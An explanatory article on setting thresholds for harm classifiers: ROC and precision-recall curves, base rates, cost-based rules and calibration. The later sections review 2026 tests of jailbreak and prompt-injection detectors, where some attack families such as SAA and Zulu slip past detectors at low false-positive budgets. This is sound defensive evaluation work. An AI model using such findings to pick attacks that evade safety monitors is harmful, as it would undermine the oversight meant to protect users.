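# Choosing and calibrating decision thresholds for harm classifiers

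## What a threshold does to a classifier's errors

A harm classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for how likely, or how severe, a given harm is. Companies that offer AI chat systems run harm classifiers alongside the main model to catch, for example, requests for help with a weapon or threats against someone. Many are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted for this one job. To act on the score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system blocks the message, reroutes it to a more restricted model or sends it to a human reviewer.

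Choosing a threshold is hard because the scores of harmful and benign items overlap. A nurse's question about lethal doses may score higher than a poisoner's politely worded one, and then no threshold classifies both correctly. With the same classifier, a lower threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more benign ones, and a higher one does the reverse.

Most of the theory behind choosing a threshold is older than language models. Radar engineers developed the main diagram, the ROC curve, during the Second World War, and researchers in medicine, fraud detection and computer security later argued over how to read it when the events of interest are rare.

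### The four outcomes

Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At one threshold its classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones. Every request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful (100) | Benign (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 9,999 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (misses) | 989,901 true negatives |

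The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags, here 1%. These two rates make up the threshold's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here one request in 10,000.

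Now suppose the operator raises the threshold, which lowers the TPR to 70% and the FPR to 0.1%. The classifier flags 70 harmful requests and about 1,000 benign ones, so precision rises to 6.5%, though roughly 14 flags in 15 are still wrong. Compared with the lower threshold, it misses 20 more harmful requests but flags about 9,000 fewer benign ones.

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is misleading here. A filter that never flags anything gets 99.99% of these requests right, while the filter with the 90% TPR gets 99.0% right. Provost and Fawcett make the same point in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* with two classes in a ratio of 999 to 1, where always guessing the common class gives an accuracy of 99.9%.

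### Why rare harms make for poor precision

A precision of 0.9% looks like the mark of a bad classifier, but it comes mostly from the sizes of the two groups. With π for prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the odds before any flag, π / (1 − π), multiplied by TPR / FPR. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The lower threshold multiplies them by 90 and the higher one by 700, so at either threshold a flagged item is still much more likely to be harmless than harmful.

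Catching more of the harmful requests barely improves precision. If the classifier caught all 100 at an FPR of 1%, precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct at a TPR of 70%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.007%, or about 70 flagged requests per million benign ones.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that scans computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson first illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

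The intrusion case assumes a small computer installation with a few dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so prevalence is 2 in 100,000. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that misses nothing has a precision of 66%. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces precision by only 8 points, to 58%. Precision falls much further if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, to about 2% even for a detector that misses nothing.

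These inputs were assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledges, and so was the idea that a security officer would tolerate alarms that are false half the time. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting alarms well before half of them are false. Several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for the scenario.

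How much low precision matters for a harm classifier depends on what happens after a flag. Human reviewers will stop looking carefully if only one flag in a hundred is a real case. An automatic block at the lower threshold in the example turns away 9,999 people who did nothing wrong in order to stop 90 harmful requests. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, a precision of 1% may be acceptable.

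### Drawing the two curves

An operating point describes one threshold. To compare all thresholds, researchers draw a curve by moving the threshold through the whole range of scores. With five harmful and five benign messages, for example, the threshold starts above every score and drops past one message at a time. Each harmful message it passes raises the TPR by one fifth, and each benign message raises the FPR by one fifth.

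| Threshold just below | Message it passes | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision | Precision with ten times the benign messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | benign | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | harmful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | benign | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
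| 0.40 | benign | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | benign | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | benign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing. It then goes up two steps, right one, up two, right two, up one and right two, ending in the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up and then straight across. Random scores give the diagonal on average.

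The precision-recall curve uses the same ten rows but plots precision on the vertical axis and recall on the horizontal. As the threshold falls, recall never decreases, but precision drops with each benign message flagged and recovers with each harmful one, so the curve is a sawtooth. It ends at a precision of 0.50, the share of harmful messages in the set.

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The five harmful and five benign messages here make 25 pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A random classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

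The last column of the table shows the effect of prevalence. If there are ten benign messages at each benign score instead of one, the FPR in every row stays the same, because benign flags and benign messages both grow tenfold. The TPR also stays the same, because it depends only on harmful messages, so the ROC curve and its area of 0.80 do not change. Precision counts harmful and benign flags together, so at a threshold just below 0.60 it falls from 0.80 to 0.29. The area under the precision-recall curve, taken as the average precision at the five harmful messages, falls from 0.84 to 0.53.

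Joining points with straight lines on a precision-recall plot overstates the classifier's performance. Straight lines are valid on an ROC plot because an operator can reach any point on the line between two thresholds by choosing at random between them. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives a case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which joining a single measured point to the ends of the precision-recall plot with straight lines yields an area under the curve of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

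### How each curve misleads

Davis and Goadrich also argued that ROC curves look too optimistic when positives are rare, because the FPR's denominator is so large that thousands of extra false positives barely change it. They constructed two rankings of 20 positives among 2,000 negatives. The first puts more than half of the positives near the very top and has an AUROC of 0.813. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but its area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.038, compared with 0.514 for the first. The two measures can disagree here only because the ROC curves cross. If one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, its precision-recall curve is also nowhere below the other's.

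Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, reached a similar view through simulation. At one point on their ROC curve, the classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, this produces 160 false positives and a precision of about three quarters, but with 10,000 negatives it produces 1,600 false positives and a precision of about one quarter. They also tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes (genes for short regulatory molecules) on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054, while another, with an AUROC of 0.772, had nearly twice that area.

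Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on datasets with one, nine or 99 negatives for every positive. AUROC stayed constant while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically, and neither subtracting the random baseline nor dividing by it corrected for the difference. They argue that imbalance does not inflate AUROC, because the ROC curve describes only the classifier, while the precision-recall curve also depends on the dataset. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the ROC curve. When only the top scores matter, they recommend a partial AUROC, which measures the area up to some maximum FPR, such as 10%.

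*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the difference between the two areas. AUROC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each harmful item's score in turn. The precision-recall area also averages those rates, but first divides each by the share of all items flagged at that threshold. High thresholds flag few items, so false positives near the top of the ranking have more effect on the precision-recall area. Among the ten messages, swapping the benign message at 0.80 with the harmful one at 0.70 adds 0.04 to the AUROC, and so does swapping the pair at 0.40 and 0.30. The first swap adds 0.05 to the precision-recall area, while the second adds less than 0.02.

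McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes are more serious, not on how rare positives are. If false alarms are more serious, it makes sense to use the precision-recall area, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If misses are more serious, the harmful items with low scores matter most, and the precision-recall area gives those the least weight. They also proved that when positives are rare enough in one group, the correction to the ranking that most improves the precision-recall area involves only items in the other group. A company that used this measure to choose between guard models could end up with one that had improved only in the languages where harmful requests are common.

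The critics of the precision-recall area have the stronger argument about what the numbers mean, but the warning about AUROC still applies when setting a threshold. An operator works at one point on the ROC curve, usually far to the left. The part of the curve with an FPR below 1% covers a hundredth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore, in principle, catch nothing at those rates.

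Precision figures mislead in a different way, because they depend on how much of the test set is harmful. Developers often test on sets that are half harmful because harmful examples are so scarce in live traffic. On such a set, the filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 98.9%. At the same threshold, its precision in the example's traffic is 0.9%. Without the prevalence in the test set, a precision figure or the area under a precision-recall curve is almost useless for predicting performance in deployment. The TPR at a stated low FPR, together with an estimate of live prevalence, is much more useful.

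### Capping the false-positive rate

Neither area determines a threshold, but there are two classical rules for choosing one. The simpler to apply is the Neyman-Pearson rule, which is to set a limit on the FPR and take the highest TPR within it. Provost and Fawcett describe it as a way of comparing classifiers, and show three classifiers, each of which is best at a different FPR limit. For a single classifier, applying the rule means lowering the threshold until the FPR reaches the limit. In the ten-message example, a limit of 20% puts the threshold just below 0.60, where the TPR is 80%.

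A false-positive budget is a limit on the false-positive rate (FPR). It is practical when harm is rare, because nearly every flag is then a false positive and the FPR determines reviewers' workload. If reviewers can handle about 1,000 flags per million requests, the budget is about 0.1%, regardless of the classifier or the amount of harm.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, note that the scores used by the rule can be strict probabilities or uncalibrated numbers, as long as a higher score goes with a higher chance of belonging to the positive class. Squaring every score, for example, would change the threshold but not the decisions.

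Meeting the budget is difficult because the operator sees only a sample of benign traffic. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, with scores from two overlapping bell curves, and in each dataset chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's FPR within 5%. Only about half of those thresholds met the limit on the whole population. Cross-validation, which estimates the rate by averaging over several splits of the data, did no better. A threshold whose FPR is right at the limit in the sample is about as likely to exceed the limit in the population as to fall below it. They recommend setting the threshold at a higher rank among benign scores held out of training, which keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below a level that the user chooses.

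The rule doesn't provide a way to choose the budget. A budget of 0.1% might be far too tight if 0.2% would double the number of attacks caught, or far too loose if each false alarm locks a paying customer out of an account. Choosing one requires weighing missed attacks against false alarms.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

The cost rule makes that comparison explicit. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing, and let p be the probability that a particular item is harmful. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

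(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore:

flag when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The best threshold is a probability of 0.5 if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad. The widely used library scikit-learn defaults to 0.5 for two-class problems, although according to its documentation this is most likely not optimal for the task at hand.

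Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that it can be right to treat an item as harmful when it is probably benign. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In one version of the example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 4%. The same reasoning suggests different thresholds for different harms, since missing a plan for a poison is worse than missing an insult.

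The cost rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per item at an operating point as:

π × (1 − TPR) × c_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × c_FP

Two operating points cost the same when the line between them has the slope:

(change in TPR) / (change in FPR) = (c_FP / c_FN) × ((1 − π) / π)

All points on a line with this slope are equally good, and lines nearer the top left corner are better. The best operating point is the point on the curve that lies on the best of these lines. In their example, benign items outnumber positives five to one. With equal costs, the slope is 5 and the best point is on the steep left part of the curve, where the threshold is strict. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best point moves far to the right.

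The slope rule and the probability threshold are equivalent. Over a narrow band of scores, the slope of the ROC curve is the share of harmful items that fall in the band divided by the share of benign items that do. Multiplying the slope by the prevalence odds, π / (1 − π), gives the odds that an item in the band is harmful. The cost rule sets those odds equal to c_FP / c_FN at the threshold, and solving for the slope gives the expression above.

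Among the million requests, moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 20 more harmful requests and adds about 9,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 450 times as bad as a false alarm. The probability form gives the same result, since 0.22% of the roughly 9,020 extra flagged requests are harmful, which equals 1 / (1 + 450). The lower threshold's average precision of 0.9% is the wrong number for this decision because it includes requests that the higher threshold would have caught anyway. Few operators could say in advance how bad a missed request is, but many could say whether they would accept 450 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught.

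Prevalence affects the threshold chosen by the cost rule but not the one chosen by the Neyman-Pearson rule. With equal costs and the original ten messages, the slope is 1 and the best threshold is just below 0.60. With ten times as many benign messages, the slope is 10 and the best threshold rises to just below 0.90, where the classifier misses three harmful messages but raises no false alarms. An operator who limits the FPR to 20% would keep the threshold just below 0.60 in both cases.

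The cost rule in its probability form needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. Without calibration, comparing the score with c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) is meaningless. A classifier can rank items well without being calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, whose rankings tend to be correct while their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and advises finding a suitable cut-off on the raw score by experiment. Using the ROC slope also avoids the need for calibrated scores, since it requires only a measured ROC curve, the two costs and the prevalence. Otherwise, someone has to adjust the scores until they match observed frequencies, which is called probability calibration.

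A calibrated score is accurate only at the prevalence used to calibrate it. Elkan proved how to convert a probability from one prevalence to another, assuming that the proportions of harmful and benign items change but the items within each class look the same as before. The conversion multiplies the score's odds by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old. For example, a score that corresponds to a 99% probability of harm on a test set that is half harmful corresponds to about 1% in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful.

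## A 2026 test of jailbreak detectors at low false-positive rates

A threshold stays within its false-positive limit only as long as the traffic resembles the benign sample used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well jailbreak detectors stay within that limit, and how many jailbreaks they still catch when the limit is low. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chat model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Because jailbreaks often disguise the request in harmless-looking wording, most of the detectors tested examine the chat model's internal computation as well as the text.

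### The detectors and the data

Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called hidden states. HiddenDetect measures how closely these hidden states point in a direction associated with refusals. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights, and compares them with the gradients for known safe and unsafe prompts. The linear probe is a logistic regression fitted to the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The test also includes a baseline filter that uses only the text and measures its perplexity, meaning how improbable the words are according to a language model.

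The fourth internal detector, MTK, comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It keeps a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer, it ranks the bank by similarity to the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest benign references:

average rank = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k

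Here m₁ is the number of malicious references that are closer than the nearest benign one, m₂ the number closer than the second nearest, and so on. If k = 3 and the three nearest references are all benign, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. If two malicious references are closer than all three, the benign ranks are 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. An isolation forest, an algorithm that gives high scores to unusual items, then checks whether the sequence of averages across the layers looks like that of a benign prompt. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5%.

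Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks came from twelve published families, most of them with 500 prompts. The benign prompts came from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts that real users sent to chatbots.

For a budget α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores:

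τ = Q₁₋α of the scores s(x; R), for all x in C

C is the set of benign prompts used to set the threshold, and s(x; R) is the score of prompt x when the detector has reference data R. With 200 Dolly prompts and a budget of 5%, the formula puts the threshold where ten of the 200 scores lie above it. The formula uses no attack prompts, so it doesn't ensure that the detector catches any. Many papers call this step calibration, although it doesn't make scores match probabilities.

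Tehabsim and colleagues used budgets of 5%, for comparison with earlier papers, and 1%, which they consider closer to what a deployed system needs.

### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

On prompts like those it came from, the threshold worked. With a threshold from 200 Dolly prompts, MTK on Llama-2 flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. The next step was to apply the Dolly thresholds to ToxicChat and measure the realised FPR, the rate that a fixed threshold produces on new traffic. The budget was 5% in every case:

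| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates are over budget, and so are 19 of the 20 on WildChat. Chance explains little of this. A threshold set on only 200 prompts will be somewhat off (see the section on ConformalGuard), but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that sampling error alone should rarely push the rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the rates in the table are higher than that. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold. Hidden jailbreaks among the users' prompts don't explain the high rates either, since removing WildChat prompts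 with obvious jailbreak markers changed little.

MTK and the linear probe flagged too many prompts partly because their reference data include Dolly prompts. Other Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, which lowers the threshold set on them. But the perplexity filter has no reference data and still flagged two to three times as many prompts as intended, so ordinary differences between curated and real prompts must matter too. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and WildChat thresholds likewise worked better on ToxicChat, although neither transfer was exact.

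The same failure occurred in another test, despite a much larger sample and a much stricter limit. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page). At each of several layers, the detector finds the training examples whose hidden states are most similar to the new input's and calculates the share that are malicious. Its score is the average of these shares. The threshold had to keep the FPR on validation data at or below 0.1%, which for text allowed 14 false positives among 14,292 benign prompts.

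On the test set, with Google's Gemma-3 as the underlying model, SALLIE flagged 36 of 600 benign texts, or 6%, which is 60 times the 0.1% limit. Almost all the validation prompts were exam questions, while the test texts came from three other sources. SALLIE flagged 11% of the Dolly instructions and 7% of the texts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but none of the hotel reviews.

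Azov and colleagues had also used the validation data to choose the layers and other settings, which could have made the 0.1% target look easier to reach than it was. But when they took those settings from a configuration shared between models and adjusted only the threshold, the actual false-positive rate was still 4.3%. The size of the error also depended on the model. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5, SALLIE flagged only 3 of the 600 texts. PIShield, another detector tested under the same 0.1% rule, flagged nearly all of them.

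Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found similar gaps in prompt-injection detectors at their default thresholds. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs (the records and confirmations that software returns to an AI agent) in one benchmark and 67% in another. Across 15 detectors, the false-positive rate on ordinary text did not predict the rate on tool outputs, though the detectors ranked fairly similarly on the two sets of tool outputs. A few hundred benign examples from an operator's own service are therefore probably more useful than many thousands from somewhere else.

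### What a corrected threshold costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This lowered MTK's realised FPR on separate ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell sharply. Averaged over the twelve attack families, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, while GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. Detection rose only for HiddenDetect on Mistral, from 3.7% to 9.4%, because its Dolly threshold had been stricter than the budget required.

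Detection rates fell because the thresholds changed, not because the detectors got worse. Each detector gave the attacks and the ToxicChat prompts the same scores under both thresholds, so its ROC curve on that traffic did not change. The earlier, higher detection rates came from thresholds that gave an FPR of 16% to 30% on real prompts. A published TPR "at 5% FPR" can therefore describe a detector that would flag a quarter of a service's ordinary prompts.

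### High AUROC with almost no detection

The averages hide large differences between families. These are MTK's results on Llama-2 for seven of the twelve, with the threshold reset on ToxicChat for a 5% budget:

| Attack family | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| IJP | 0.981 | 96.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
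| JailJudge | 0.895 | 54.8% |

SAA and PAIR have nearly the same AUROC, but MTK catches 77% of the PAIR prompts and only 11% of the SAA prompts because the two families' scores are spread differently. For example, if every prompt in a family scores higher than exactly 94 of 100 benign prompts, the family's AUROC is 0.94. With a false-positive budget of 5%, the threshold lies above the whole family and the detector catches none of it, while a budget of 6% lets it catch every prompt.

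The SAA prompts come close to this extreme. The TPR on them rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the realised FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. The benign test set had 500 prompts, so this increase in FPR amounts to 11 more false positives.

When scores are more spread out, the same AUROC goes with much better detection. If the benign and attack scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the TPR would be:

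TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By this formula, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a TPR of 72% at an FPR of 5%, but Tehabsim and colleagues measured 11% for SAA. They made the same comparison and found large shortfalls for several families. Even by the formula, the TPR would be only 46% at an FPR of 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

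The released SAA prompts all use the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the text that the attack adds, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests.

Other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and TPR. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. With SAA excluded, this was true of nine pairings, and Zulu was one of these families in eight of them.

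### The 1% budget

At a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. That best result came from the linear probe on Llama-3:

| Detector on Llama-3 | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 5% budget | Mean TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
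| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The three detectors with the highest AUROC rank in the opposite order by attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone choosing among them by AUROC would pick MTK, which catches less than half as many attacks as the probe at that rate. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking, because they had to adapt GradSafe to three of the four models and HiddenDetect to all four.

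A detector with a poor average score can also be useful against particular attacks. The perplexity filter's mean AUROC is not much better than chance, yet at a 1% false-positive rate it catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models, including the two Llama models on which MTK misses them. It does much worse on attacks written in fluent language, so Tehabsim and colleagues suggest using it alongside the internal detectors.

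### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a low TPR. In a ranking failure, the detector does not score the attacks above benign prompts, and no sensible threshold can correct that. For example, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.09, far worse than guessing. In an operating-point failure, the attacks outscore most benign prompts, but enough benign prompts score even higher to use up the false-positive budget. MTK fails this way on the same model and attack family, with an AUROC of 0.918 and a TPR of 0.2%.

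With a fixed false-positive limit, both failures let the attacks through, but they call for different changes. Raising the limit slightly would be enough for MTK to catch the SAA prompts on Llama-2, whereas HiddenDetect on Llama-3 would need different scores.

One way to identify a ranking failure is to search for a good threshold using the test labels. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes this check on benign prompts that resemble attacks. For one detector, no threshold reduced the FPR on these prompts to 5% while still catching at least half of the attacks. An operator choosing a threshold without the labels could do no better.

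### Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR

Tehabsim and colleagues argue that AUROC can hide what happens at low FPRs, and they support this by citing a privacy paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Like a harm classifier, it scores each record and applies a threshold.

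Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are right 50.05% of the time, but only the first is a real threat to anyone's privacy, even though its AUROC is just 0.51 or so.

Their experiments showed the same problem in published attacks. A simple attack on an image classifier was about 60% accurate on a balanced test but had a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data, only 48% were. Another attack was only 53.5% accurate but had a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred this to precision and recall because the share of training records in the population is often unknown.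 The share of harmful requests in a service's traffic is often unknown too.

The measure is much older. Carlini and colleagues note that designing for low false-positive rates was already typical in computer security, citing work on spam, malware and network intrusions. In medicine, McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate in detail and showed how to calculate its confidence limits.

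*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to harm classifiers. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, caught 49.7% of toxic prompts at an FPR of 1% but only 5.25% at 0.1%. The paper's detector, which uses the chat model's probabilities for the first word of its reply, caught 81.2% and 42.5% at the same two rates. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt-injection detectors and reported that its detector caught 65.3% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier one.

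Two published figures for "TPR at 1% FPR" may not be comparable. Liu chose each threshold on the same benign items used for the test, which guaranteed the target FPR, and notes that this favours the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on separate prompts and reported the actual FPR alongside the TPR, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

Measuring performance at very low FPRs also requires many benign prompts. The ToxicChat test set that Hu and colleagues used has 4,721, so an FPR of 0.1% allows four false positives and 0.01% allows none. The TPR at 0.01% therefore depends on the single highest-scoring benign prompt, and one wrong label could change it greatly.

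#### Logarithmic axes

Carlini and colleagues also recommended drawing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give FPRs from 0.1% to 1% as much space as those from 10% to 100%. Random guessing still gives a straight diagonal, so it is easy to see where a curve drops to chance level or below. The simple attack with 60% accuracy looks better than chance overall on an ordinary plot, but the logarithmic plot shows that it does no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

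A logarithmic vertical axis suits privacy attacks, where catching even 1% of the records matters. It suits harm classifiers less well, because the difference between catching 40% and 80% of attacks looks no larger than the difference between 0.4% and 0.8%. Using the logarithmic scale only for the FPR avoids this.

#### Partial AUROC

McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to calculate the partial AUROC, which Richardson and colleagues recommend when only the top scores matter, and how to estimate its variance. Up to a maximum FPR of β, a perfect classifier has an area of β and random guessing has an area of β²/2. Since these limits are hard to interpret, the software package *pROC* offers a rescaled version based on McClish's formula, in which a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5:

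rescaled partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2))

For the earlier family whose prompts all outscore exactly 94 of 100 benign prompts, the full AUROC is 0.94. Up to an FPR of 10%, the area is 0.04 and the rescaled value is 0.68. Up to 5%, the area is zero and the rescaled value is 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The partial area reveals the problem only if the maximum FPR is close to the false-positive budget the operator will use.

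*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports the partial area under the ROC curve alongside the TPR at low FPRs, on the grounds that an area is more stable than a single point. But the two measures can lead to different conclusions. In head-scan data that McClish analysed, two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0% to 10%, according to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. The partial area is useful for comparing detectors before the operator has chosen a maximum FPR. After that, the TPR at the chosen FPR is the detection rate the operator can expect.

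### How reference data shift detection between families

MTK's results also depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank many times while keeping the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. On Mistral, the share of SAA prompts caught ranged from 0% to 100%. In a related experiment with about 50 random seeds, the average AUROC changed relatively little, but every run had at least one sizeable family with a TPR below 20%. The seeds in MTK's released code ranked first on three models and second on the fourth, so results from those seeds alone look better than those from a typical run. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why those seeds ranked so high.

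Redrawing the bank at random doesn't show which prompts make the difference, so they also changed it deliberately. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. The table gives the TPR for SAA, followed by the average TPR for the other eleven families:

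| Model | Original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
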